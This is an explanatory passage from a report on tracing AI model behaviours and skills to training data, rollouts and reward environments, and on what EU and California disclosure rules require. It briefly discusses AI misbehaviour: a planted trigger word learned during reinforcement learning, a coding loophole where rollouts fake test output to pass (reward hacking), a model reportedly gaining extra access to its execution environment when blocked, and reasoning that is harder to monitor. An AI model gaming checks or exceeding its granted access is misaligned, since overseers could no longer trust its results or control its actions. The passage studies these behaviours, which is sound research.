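Even MAGIC's accurate rankings did not carry over to other training runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of individual blocks of text had a correlation of only −0.01 to 0.09 with the old one. The pattern across data families did repeat, with worked examples and isolated arithmetic facts consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

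A family that is over-represented at both ends has strong effects, but the model may not need it. To find out, Lee and colleagues removed one family at a time and retrained the model from the point where the skill first appeared. They repeated each removal three times.

| Removed from the data | What it looks like | Average problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 17, multiply by 2, add 6, with each result in the test's format | 0 |
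| Isolated facts | 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Code | `x = 17`, then `x = x * 2` | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | "Start with 17. Multiply by 2 to get 34." | 144 |
| The same amount of random data | – | 148 |

Removing the worked examples eliminated the skill, as measured by the test. However, the worked examples were also the only family written in the test's format, so the model may have lost the format as well as the arithmetic. Removing the isolated facts had a smaller effect, which is easier to interpret because those facts neither used the test's format nor chained operations together.

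### When the model writes its own training data

All these methods assume a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, an early rollout changes the weights, which changes later rollouts, and those change the weights again. Retraining without the early rollout therefore requires generating new data from that point on, rather than reusing the data from the original run.

Removing a rollout is ambiguous under GRPO, because each attempt's advantage depends on the rest of its group. In the earlier factoring example, two of eight attempts were correct and each had an advantage of +1.73. If the developer deletes one of the correct attempts before calculating the advantages, the other becomes the only success among seven and its advantage rises to +2.45. This partly offsets the deletion, because training now reinforces a similar attempt more strongly. If the developer deletes the same attempt after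 the calculation, the other's advantage stays at +1.73.

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) published the first attribution method for this kind of training. They worked with PPO, mostly on games and simulated vehicles and robots, and avoided the feedback problem by studying one round at a time. Within a round the rollouts are fixed, so gradient similarity can estimate which recorded actions pushed the model towards higher rewards. The most harmful records often had badly wrong advantage estimates, such as a high advantage for a poor move in a maze. Removing harmful records and repeating the round consistently improved performance. The researchers acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning across rounds.

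One round can be misleading. In a game about landing a spacecraft, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found actions that looked harmful in the short term but helped the model later. Their method follows a removal into later rounds. If Δ is how far the removal has shifted the model's weights by update *j* of round *t*, then

$$\Delta_t^{(j)}=A_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(j-1)}+B_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(0)}$$

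The first term carries the existing shift through the next update. The second term adds the effect of different rollouts, which depend on how far the weights had shifted when the round began.

The second term made very little difference. On two simulated robots, the method's correlation with retraining was 0.191 and 0.218 without the term, and 0.192 and 0.218 with it. Plain gradient similarity scored 0.055 and 0.138. So although removing one rollout can alter every later one, the resulting change may be small. But the test covered only two consecutive rounds, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training collected data in about 650 rounds. Even the better correlations are too low to identify individual causes with any confidence.

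Attribution can still help in choosing what to train on. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) used PPO to train language models with 1 to 8 billion weights on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. They compared each rollout's gradient with the gradient on a set of reference solutions, discarded rollouts whose gradients pointed the opposite way, and gave more weight to those that matched best. This produced statistically significant improvements in 36 of 45 settings. Among rollouts with correct answers, the discarded ones more often had reasoning that did not support the answer.

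These scores measure how useful a rollout is at one step, but do not explain how a finished model acquired a behaviour. The method's reference solutions are also a human source that is easy to overlook. They affect which rollouts the model learns from, even though the reinforcement learning does not train the model to reproduce them.

### A planted behaviour

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. The study used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, rewarding it for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, about half the rollouts could receive a bonus for containing QZXBT. An attribution method should be able to find the rollouts that received the bonus. Nautiyal released the setup as a test kit called BehaviorTrace.

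The association began before the reinforcement learning, when the model trained for 200 steps on ten written examples that paired the two words. These examples are source documents in the ordinary sense. The experiment tests which rollouts then strengthened the association.

Nautiyal confirmed by retraining that the rewarded rollouts contributed to the behaviour. In three runs, removing the responsible rollouts and retraining lowered the rate at which the model produced QZXBT on 20 test prompts by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of random rollouts made no difference in any run. In the first run, the model still produced the word about 65% of the time after the removal, which shows how much the written examples had contributed. These tests used an earlier, closely matched setup in which the bonus was available throughout training.

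The attribution methods were much worse at finding those rollouts. The table shows results from the three main runs. The upper rows give the share of top-ranked rollouts that had received the bonus, when every rollout in a training step gets the same score. The lower rows give the probability of ranking a rollout with the behaviour above one without it from the same group.

| Test | Ranking by | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
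|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right steps | Best method aimed at the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| | Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| | Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Finding the right rollouts | Gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| | Size of the gradient alone | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| | Chance | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The targeted methods found the right steps more than four times as often as chance, but the size of the gradient (second row) did about as well, even though it contains no information about QZXBT. GRPO learns only from differences in score within a group, so a bonus for some of the attempts leads to a large update. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model was learning something, which in this experiment happened to be the steps with the bonus.

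Results for individual rollouts varied so much between runs that a developer who did only one run could have reported either a success or a failure. Gradient direction failed in the first run and worked moderately well in the other two, while gradient size failed in the second. In the second run, generating new rollouts from the same saved model lowered the score for gradient direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which was enough to change the conclusion.

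The lower rows already correct for another confound, the probability the model assigned to each rollout's text. By the time of this test, between 82% and 93% of the rollouts contained QZXBT, so a rollout without it was unusual for the model. Ranking rollouts by this probability alone identified the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method.

Nautiyal also could not examine the original rollouts because the training logs contained only their hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it can confirm a match but cannot be used to recover the text. The rollout-level test therefore used new rollouts from a saved checkpoint. These resemble the rollouts that trained the model, but they could not have caused its behaviour because it was not trained on them.

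In all three runs, the gradient for the QZXBT tokens alone did point in a consistent direction when Nautiyal compared it with the gradient for the same tokens elsewhere in the model's real responses. In a whole response, the many ordinary tokens mask this signal. Scoring short passages might therefore work better than scoring whole rollouts, at least for a behaviour that consists of a particular word. But a text search would find such a behaviour, so it hardly needs attribution. It is unclear whether the approach would help with something like flattery, which has no fixed wording.

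The experiment gives a reason to distrust any attribution result that lacks a comparison with gradient size and a repeat with another seed. It covers only one small model, one planted word and one algorithm, so it does not show that attribution must fail in larger runs.

### Tracing a habit to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a successful investigation in widely used models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%, and they became more frequent in later models. OpenAI found that 66.7% of the mentions came from the 2.5% of responses that used a "Nerdy" personality setting. On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

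The researchers compared how each reward signal had scored rollouts from the same training task that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins. They did not look for the particular rollouts that had taught the model this habit. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured rollouts that mentioned the creatures. As mentions increased under the Nerdy prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

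This evidence points strongly to one reward signal, although OpenAI does not report retraining a model with only that signal removed. The habit also reached later models through supervised training, because developers had reused rollouts as training examples. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Someone who started with those examples could have traced the habit to them without finding the reward that had made such text common.

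### From documents to stages of training

The unit of training data to which an investigator can trace a behaviour depends on what the model learned and on whether that unit exists in more than one run. For a fact, a single document is often a small enough unit. If the model learned a customer's reference number, for example, an investigator can search the data for that number. But many documents can teach the same skill, so removing one of them may change nothing.

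Single rollouts are the least promising unit for tracing a behaviour. A second run with a different seed will not generate the same rollouts, so a ranking of them cannot be replicated. Removing all the rollouts that share a property can work, as the QZXBT experiment shows, but the investigator must already know what the property is.

Data families and environments exist before training starts, so a developer can leave the same one out of several runs. There are also far fewer of them. Lee and colleagues needed only 18 retrained models to test five kinds of data and a random control, three times each. The three control models varied little, solving between 143 and 155 problems, so the effect of removing the worked examples was clear.

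The equivalent test for reinforcement learning would be to retrain the model without one environment or reward signal. None of these studies did that with a large model, so the evidence for tracing skills to environments is weaker than the evidence for tracing them to data families. The test could also miss a cause. If two environments both reward a model for checking its work, removing only one might leave the habit intact.

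The effect of a whole training stage is the easiest to test, because a developer who has saved the model before and after the stage can compare the two without retraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gains on the AIME, for example, came during reinforcement learning. But this comparison can credit a stage with something that an earlier stage made possible. Lee and colleagues pretrained one small model on web text and another on code, with no arithmetic lessons in either, and neither model solved any of the 200 test problems. After identical arithmetic training, the model pretrained on web text solved 26 and the one pretrained on code solved 130.

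## What disclosure rules and developers record about this training

People outside a developer cannot retrain its model with one of the training environments left out, and they seldom know which environments the developer used, so they have to rely on what it publishes. In the European Union, the AI Act sets a minimum by requiring anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the market to publish a summary of the content used to train it, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

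### The EU template

The summary must cover data from every stage of training, including reinforcement learning. But the rules cover only data, and much of what shapes a model during reinforcement learning is hard to describe as data.

Section 2.5 of the template covers synthetic data, meaning data made to train the model "directly on the outputs of another AI model". The word "another" probably excludes R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, because R1-Zero wrote them itself during the run that trained it. DeepSeek-R1's 600,000 filtered reasoning examples would probably count, since an earlier model wrote them. The section also covers AI feedback in reinforcement learning, so a developer who uses a second language model as a judge should report the judge.

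Developers state whether they used synthetic data, whether it was text, images or something else, and which models produced it. They name models that are on the market and give some information about those that are not. In some cases they also give a general description of the unreleased model's training data, so that nobody can hide a source by passing it through an intermediate model. They do not have to report how much synthetic data they used, what tasks it covered or how they filtered it.

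Section 2.6 covers all other sources, which developers describe in their own words. The template's examples include digitised paper documents, datasets labelled by hired workers, and "human generated data through reinforcement learning". The last phrase is unclear, but it probably refers to people's ratings of a model's answers.

The template has no field for verifiers, reward functions or environments. Going by its wording, the ingredients of reward training would end up in these places:

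| Ingredient | Section of the template | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Questions collected from websites | Public datasets or crawled data | Names of large datasets, main web domains |
| Solutions written by an earlier model | 2.5, synthetic data | The model's name, or some information about it |
| Scores from another model acting as judge | 2.5, synthetic data | The same |
| Ratings from people | 2.6, other sources | A description in words |
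| Problems from a generator program | 2.6, at most | A description in words |
| The model's own rollouts | None | Nothing |
| Verifier code and reward rules | None | Nothing |
| An environment's software and tools | None | Nothing |

The size figures also exclude rollouts. Developers choose one of three ranges for the amount of text, which they measure after processing but "before the training of the model", when no rollouts exist yet.

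Companies that modify somebody else's model have even less to report. If a company changes a model enough to become its legal provider, its summary covers only the content used for the change. If it used the Absolute Zero method, in which a coding model sets and solves its own tasks, the only outside content would be one program that returns its input unchanged. The company's summary could be accurate and complete without any sign that the model's average mathematics score had risen by 15 points.

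The Commission designed the template mainly to help people enforce their rights, such as copyright and data protection, and not to predict what models can do, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of the template. People can enforce those rights without knowing a model's reward function. The Commission also wants companies that build on a model to be able to check how diverse its data is, and users to be able to see whether one model was trained on another's output. The purpose closest to predicting abilities is academic research into a model's limitations and the "potential risks and harms associated with the data used".

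Some of the omissions are deliberate. The AI Act requires a summary that is comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. The Commission says it designed the template to keep confidential exactly how developers select data and train their models. The part of the template about how developers removed illegal content expressly excludes data selection meant to make the model more capable.

### The summaries that developers have filed

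Developers were slow to comply: Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries as of 12 January 2026. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July. On 2 August, the EU's AI Office gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

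The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searches for these summaries and grades them. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count for 7 August. The group's later online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries, including some from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which the group had found a summary. The tracker now also lists summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

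The tracker lists another 46 models that appear to need a summary but lack one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these gaps are debatable. For example, the list includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names it as one of the models it covers.

That document, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 all follow the template. They contain little about reward training:

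| Summary | Models that wrote synthetic data | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and unnamed internal and third-party models | Not mentioned |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | The Gemini 3 family, and possibly unnamed internal models | "Reinforcement learning data", with no description |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | None named; some were unreleased Anthropic models | Prompts and preference data |

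OpenAI gives the most useful account of synthetic data. It explains that specialised models write examples for areas where training data is scarce, and that these may cover reasoning, coding and safety. It also reports paying experienced professionals to create data that represents their work. A reader could reasonably infer that GPT-6 Astra practised office tasks and programming, but would not learn that it had any reinforcement learning, even though OpenAI states in the model's system card that it learned to reason this way.

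OpenAI discloses more about this in its voluntary documents. In its system card for GPT-5.5, it writes that its reasoning models learn through training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. This description is still general, but it identifies a disposition that a list of web domains would not reveal.

The template calls for links to the summaries of the models that wrote the synthetic data so that readers can trace where it came from, but this isn't always possible. Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family lists the Gemini 3 family as the source, which leads back to more or less the same document. Anthropic lists only kinds of model, such as "large language models", so readers have no specific summary to look up.

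One summary may also cover many models. Google's summary covers releases from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and AI Accountability Lab objects that Google trained the models in these families in significantly different ways. OpenAI states that its disclosures for GPT-6 Astra apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. If a later release differs mainly in its reward training, the summary does not have to change.

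AI Accountability Lab grades GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Claude Opus 5's summary gets a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro's gets a C+ and a C. A better grade would not necessarily mean more information about abilities, because the group grades against the law and the template. For example, it gave the section on synthetic and other data in the GPT-5.5 summary 93 out of 100 for transparency, compared with 68 for the whole document. A developer can score that highly by answering the section's questions, none of which is about verifiers or environments.

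In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard compared the early filings and found that the size ranges no longer separate models. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, falls in the same top range for text as GPT-5.5. Maynard also points out that developers supply all the answers themselves and nobody audits those answers. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but the European Commission says it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

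### California's law and the EU's confidential form

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The law counts fine-tuning as training. The summary must cover 12 items, such as who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer first used them.

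Developers must describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and this item comes closer to covering abilities than anything in the EU template. A developer with a set of 17,000 programming-contest problems would have to explain what it was for. For synthetic data, AB 2013 requires developers to say only whether they used it, and explaining its purpose is optional. The law defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. That definition easily covers extra photographs modelled on real ones, but does not easily cover a model's attempts at a Sudoku. A program that checks the finished grid is not a dataset.

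A second EU form, the model documentation form in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, comes much closer to describing reward training. Signing the Code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. In the form's section on the training process, developers describe the main stages, the methods, the key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. An accurate answer for DeepSeek-R1-Zero would have to mention reinforcement learning and a reward for correct final answers.

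The form asks only for a general description, however, so a developer could complete it without listing any environments. Developers keep the form on file and give this part to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The EU therefore has a way to find out what a developer rewarded, but the public can read only the document about content.

| | EU public summary | AB 2013 | EU model documentation form |
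|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Anyone | Anyone | Authorities on request, for the training process |
| Synthetic data | Which models wrote it | Whether the developer used it | Part of the description of data sources |
| What the training rewards | Not covered | Not covered | Covered in general terms |
| List of environments | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### Did Anthropic train Claude Mythos Preview to hack?

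A disagreement about one model shows what these disclosure gaps can leave unknown. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a test on flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, while the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so twice in several hundred attempts.

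Outside evidence supports at least part of this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks and estimated that the model was 7 months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. Companies reported many more flaws after its release, but they had also begun spending much more to find them.

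Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Anthropic may instead have used reinforcement learning on security tasks. This is plausible because there is a great deal of free software to practise on, and checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. Anthropic also had environments in which models write and run code. The results fit this explanation too, since a sharp rise in one skill often comes from training for it, and the gains were very large in security, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas.

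That pattern is weaker evidence than it seems because a general improvement in reliability could look like a sudden new security skill. As with Wang and colleagues' algebra problems, better accuracy on each step compounds over a long task. If exploiting a flaw takes 20 steps, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 79% to 98% raises its success rate on the whole task from 0.9% to 67%. On a one-step task, the success rate rises only from 79% to 98%.

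Carlini and colleagues mostly tested the model on previously unknown flaws, so it can't have memorised those answers. But it could still have used a skill it already had to produce new results.

The word "explicitly" also leaves open the possibility that a model learned security skills from training meant for something else. Developers train coding models to fix bugs, and some bugs are security flaws. Carlini and colleagues note that the improvements that help the model repair flaws also help it exploit them. A model could also be rewarded for practising a security skill by accident. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes concerning behaviour during the model's training, such as gaining extra access to its execution environment when something blocked its way. If such an attempt ended in a completed task, the reward would have strengthened a security skill in an environment meant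 to teach something else. Anthropic could then truthfully say that it had not set out to train the skill.

On the public evidence, Anthropic's statement deserves more weight than the rival explanation. Anthropic's employees know what they trained the model on, while the rival explanation is inferred from benchmark scores. But nobody outside the company can check the statement, and it is vague about the cases in between.

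### What would settle it

Anthropic could answer most of the question by listing the model's environments, with the task, what the verifier rewarded and the number of rollouts for each. If one entry described a task of breaking into test programs, with a reward for success and 2 million rollouts, the rival explanation would be largely right. If the list had only 200 such rollouts, or none, that explanation would be wrong about reinforcement learning, but Anthropic would still have to show that it had not trained the model on written examples of successful attacks.

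The list would not settle borderline cases, such as an environment for repairing flawed code. To investigate those, Anthropic could run the same security tests on versions of the model saved at different points in training. A steady rise in scores while the model practised ordinary programming would support Anthropic's account, while a jump soon after security-related environments were added would count against it. Retraining without those environments would provide stronger evidence but cost much more.

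Anthropic appears to have much of this record already. According to the *Alignment Risk Update*, before training, the company screened its environments for loopholes and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. It also scored them on whether they might encourage a model to seek power, and people reviewed those with the highest scores. During training, it monitored the model's rollouts. Anthropic acknowledges that it trained on some faulty environments before catching them. Since it can score environments for power-seeking, it could presumably score them for security too.

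The public documents contain no such list. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages but summarizes the training data and process in a few short paragraphs. It describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public web content, public and private datasets, and text from other models. After pretraining, the model underwent "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", with the stated goal of making it an assistant that acts on Anthropic's values. The summary does not mention practice at programming or security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, repeats this summary nearly word for word.

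The Mythos Preview card does discuss why the model improved so much in general. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances that human researchers made without significant help from AI. It withholds the details as sensitive but says it gave external reviewers more information. That information concerns who made the advances, and Anthropic does not present it as an answer to the question about security.

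Mythos Preview also has a public summary under the AI Act. AI Accountability Lab grades the summary C for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The template has no field for a list of environments, so even a summary with top grades would not include one.

Anthropic has a reason to keep such a list private, since it could show others how to build a model with the same skills. But where the skills came from affects what developers can do to prevent them. If they came from security environments, a developer could avoid much of the danger by leaving those environments out. If they came from general improvements, any developer who trains a model to program well enough will also make it capable of attacks, even if the training includes no security tasks or manuals.

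## What could be recorded or tested instead of sources

Researchers know little about what happens when a developer leaves one environment out of a large model's reinforcement learning. They know more about leaving out documents, which works well for some facts.

### Removing the documents

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-weight models, some with and some without text on biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their stricter filter deleted every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

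The researchers measured the effect with questions about related but harmless facts. The filtered models scored no better than chance when they could not compare the answer options. They showed no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then trained the models on text about the missing subject, as an attacker might. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best methods for suppressing knowledge after pretraining could withstand.

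O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not very many. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training text than running the training. They used a collection of 24,453 documents, which is part of a larger set of data and test questions that cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering the training data does not help if the model gets the information later. Models trained on filtered data could still use a passage containing the answer when it was in the prompt, so a model with a search tool could look up what the developer had removed.

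Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, so they could remove a sentence about catheters and keep the rest of the page. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

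The two papers give different impressions of how durable document filtering is. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. Their document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as a model treated with unlearning, which is meant to scramble knowledge after pretraining. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents raised this to 13 times. The papers used different unlearning methods and measures of recovery, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The breadth of the subject probably matters too, because medical remarks appear on many kinds of web pages, while details of how a flu virus adapts to mammals appear in relatively few papers.

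Later work uses filtering as the baseline to improve on. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether a developer could use the filtered-out text to make a model harder to retrain on the subject of that text. It also describes methods that confine what a model learns about a subject to designated weights, which the developer can then delete.

Filtering seems to work less well on dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that a tendency like toxicity needs no precise knowledge, so removing particular documents does not prevent it. Filtering can also affect other behaviour. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions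 twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the model trained with whole documents removed refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

Both papers trained models on more text to try to restore what they had removed, and neither used reinforcement learning. No published experiment appears to have removed the documents on one skill and then rewarded the model for practising it.

The closest experiments use "vintage" language models, which train only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Levine and colleagues gave their vintage models a few sample Python functions and 100 attempts at each problem. The models wrote some correct programs, all of them one-liners or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes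 a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, though with 100 attempts it could also be a lucky edit.

To turn talkie into a conversation partner, its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it to produce the kind Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of talkie's ability to follow instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. But after this training, an earlier version with 7 billion weights wrote in listicles, a style of numbered list common on the modern web. The researchers had kept the web out of the pretraining data, but the reward brought some of its style back. The machine-written prompts may also have contributed.

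The date filter was also imperfect, so Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care with later training by limiting the sample answers to words found in historical documents, but that training used examples rather than rewards.

*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is the published description of another vintage model, which was pretrained on text from before 1900 and later trained with reinforcement learning. Before the reinforcement learning, the model had also trained on physics texts and sample physics answers, so the run can't show whether rewards could have replaced that material.

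A cleaner experiment would remove everything about factoring polynomials from the pretraining data, confirm that the model cannot factor, and then train it with the factoring verifier described earlier. If the model never produced a correct answer, GRPO would have nothing to reinforce and the model would remain unable to factor. But if the model could still multiply, it might find a correct pair of factors by chance and improve from there. This outcome is plausible because Abdulsalam and colleagues' small network found shortcuts that were missing from its pretraining data.

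### Recording the reward training

Since a model can learn things through reward training that no document contains, a developer could keep a record of that training. The record would include the environments, the verifiers, the starting checkpoint and a sample of the rollouts.

The GPT-1900 description includes some of this information. It gives the algorithm, the starting checkpoint and the order of the training stages, and it identifies the evaluation questions. It also records that the published version comes from step 385, where the evaluation score peaked.

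The Allen Institute for AI published much more for its Olmo 3 models in November 2025, including checkpoints from the main training stages, the reinforcement learning questions, and the training code with its verifiers. Outsiders can use these to compare stages, look for loopholes in the verifiers, or repeat the reinforcement learning without one set of questions. They can also generate new rollouts from a checkpoint, but, as in Nautiyal's experiment, these are not the rollouts that trained the model, so the originals are worth saving.

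Recording every rollout from a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would take little storage. Even if all 5.3 million rollouts had reached the maximum length of 65,536 tokens, they would have taken up about 1.4 terabytes at four bytes per token, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody could read them all, but a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a habit that occurs in 1% of them.

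The rollouts contain information that the environment's code does not. Suppose a coding environment has a loophole, and a program can often pass by printing the expected test results without calculating anything. In a sample of 1,000 rollouts, 100 use this trick and 90 of those pass, while 450 of the other 900 pass. If the developer keeps the successful rollouts for rejection sampling, the trick appears in 90 of the 540 kept, or 16.7%, up from 10%. The Price equation, which also described the simulated policy's traits, gives the same increase:

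$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\text{Cov}(r,z)}{\bar r}=\frac{0.036}{0.54}\approx 0.067$$

Here *r* is the reward, and *z* is 1 if a rollout uses the trick and 0 otherwise. Someone could find the loophole by reading the verifier's code carefully, but they would not learn from it that the model was already trying the trick in a tenth of its attempts. If a different starting checkpoint used the trick only once in 10,000 attempts, there would be a 90% chance that none of 1,000 rollouts used it, in which case training could not yet reinforce it.

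Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training setups. According to the framework, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This agrees with the toy model in *Physics of RL*.

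A list of training environments could give some warning of reward-seeking, but it would be much less useful for predicting a model's traits in general. Someone has to define a trait before they can measure the pressure the environments put on it, and how common the trait is when reinforcement learning starts depends on earlier training.

The starting checkpoint can also decide which of two equally good methods the model learns. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates this with what it calls "rich-get-richer dynamics". Suppose a model solves a problem by one method in 10% of its attempts and by another in 1%, both always succeed, and everything else fails. The policy gradient weights each method by how often the model uses it, so the common method is initially reinforced ten times as strongly. The gap in how often the model uses them may then widen, although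 the verifier scores them equally. If the starting percentages were swapped, training would favour the other method.

Rollouts may become less informative as models improve, because a saved rollout might contain a correct answer but little sign of how the model reached it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

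### Testing for abilities

Someone who has only the finished weights can still test what the model does. A developer can also sample the base model many times before reward training, but an ability that never shows up in those samples may still appear later. Sun, Cao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new, but only with the right kind of training.

A short period of fine-tuning can help distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The models in which they had suppressed the dangerous knowledge quickly regained it. The models trained on data filtered to exclude that knowledge did not improve, which is good evidence that they had never learned it.

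Fine-tuning on relevant data is harder to interpret. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences, some of which were trained without viral data. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the models' predictions and laboratory measurements on viral proteins. They also took a model trained without viral data and trained it on the withheld data to produce a "recovered" model.

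| Model | Difference from unfiltered model before fine-tuning | Difference after 3,000 steps of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | −0.116 | −0.063 |
| Recovered | +0.025 | Within 0.001 |

All the models in the last column, including the unfiltered one, had the same fine-tuning on viral and non-viral data. This fine-tuning closed nearly half of the gap that filtering had left. The filtered model also improved after fine-tuning without viral data, so part of the recovery may have been a general improvement. No particular number of training steps separates bringing out an existing ability from teaching a new one. A tester can report how much training the ability took and compare that with an unfiltered model or one that never had the ability.

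Tests can also measure the wrong thing. On the biology benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues started from, choosing the longest of the four options gives the right answer 46% of the time. They therefore made a version that leaves out the questions three other models could answer from the options alone.

A test also can't reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to look for. It has to include a task that brings out the behaviour and a way to recognise it. Few people would have thought to count mentions of goblins before releasing GPT-5.1, and testing talkie with questions about events after 1930 would not have revealed the listicles. Open-ended testing does turn up some surprises, but only if someone notices them in the output.

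Ideas that people do not have yet are especially difficult to test for. Books describe the standard chess openings, so a player could check whether AlphaZero uses them, but nobody could write a puzzle in advance for a plan that no player had thought of.

### Reading the model itself

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such plans inside AlphaZero. AlphaZero's network represents a board position as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers took positions where AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another and compared the activations along the two lines. They then looked for directions, which are weighted combinations of the activations, that consistently scored the preferred line higher, and treated each one as a candidate concept.

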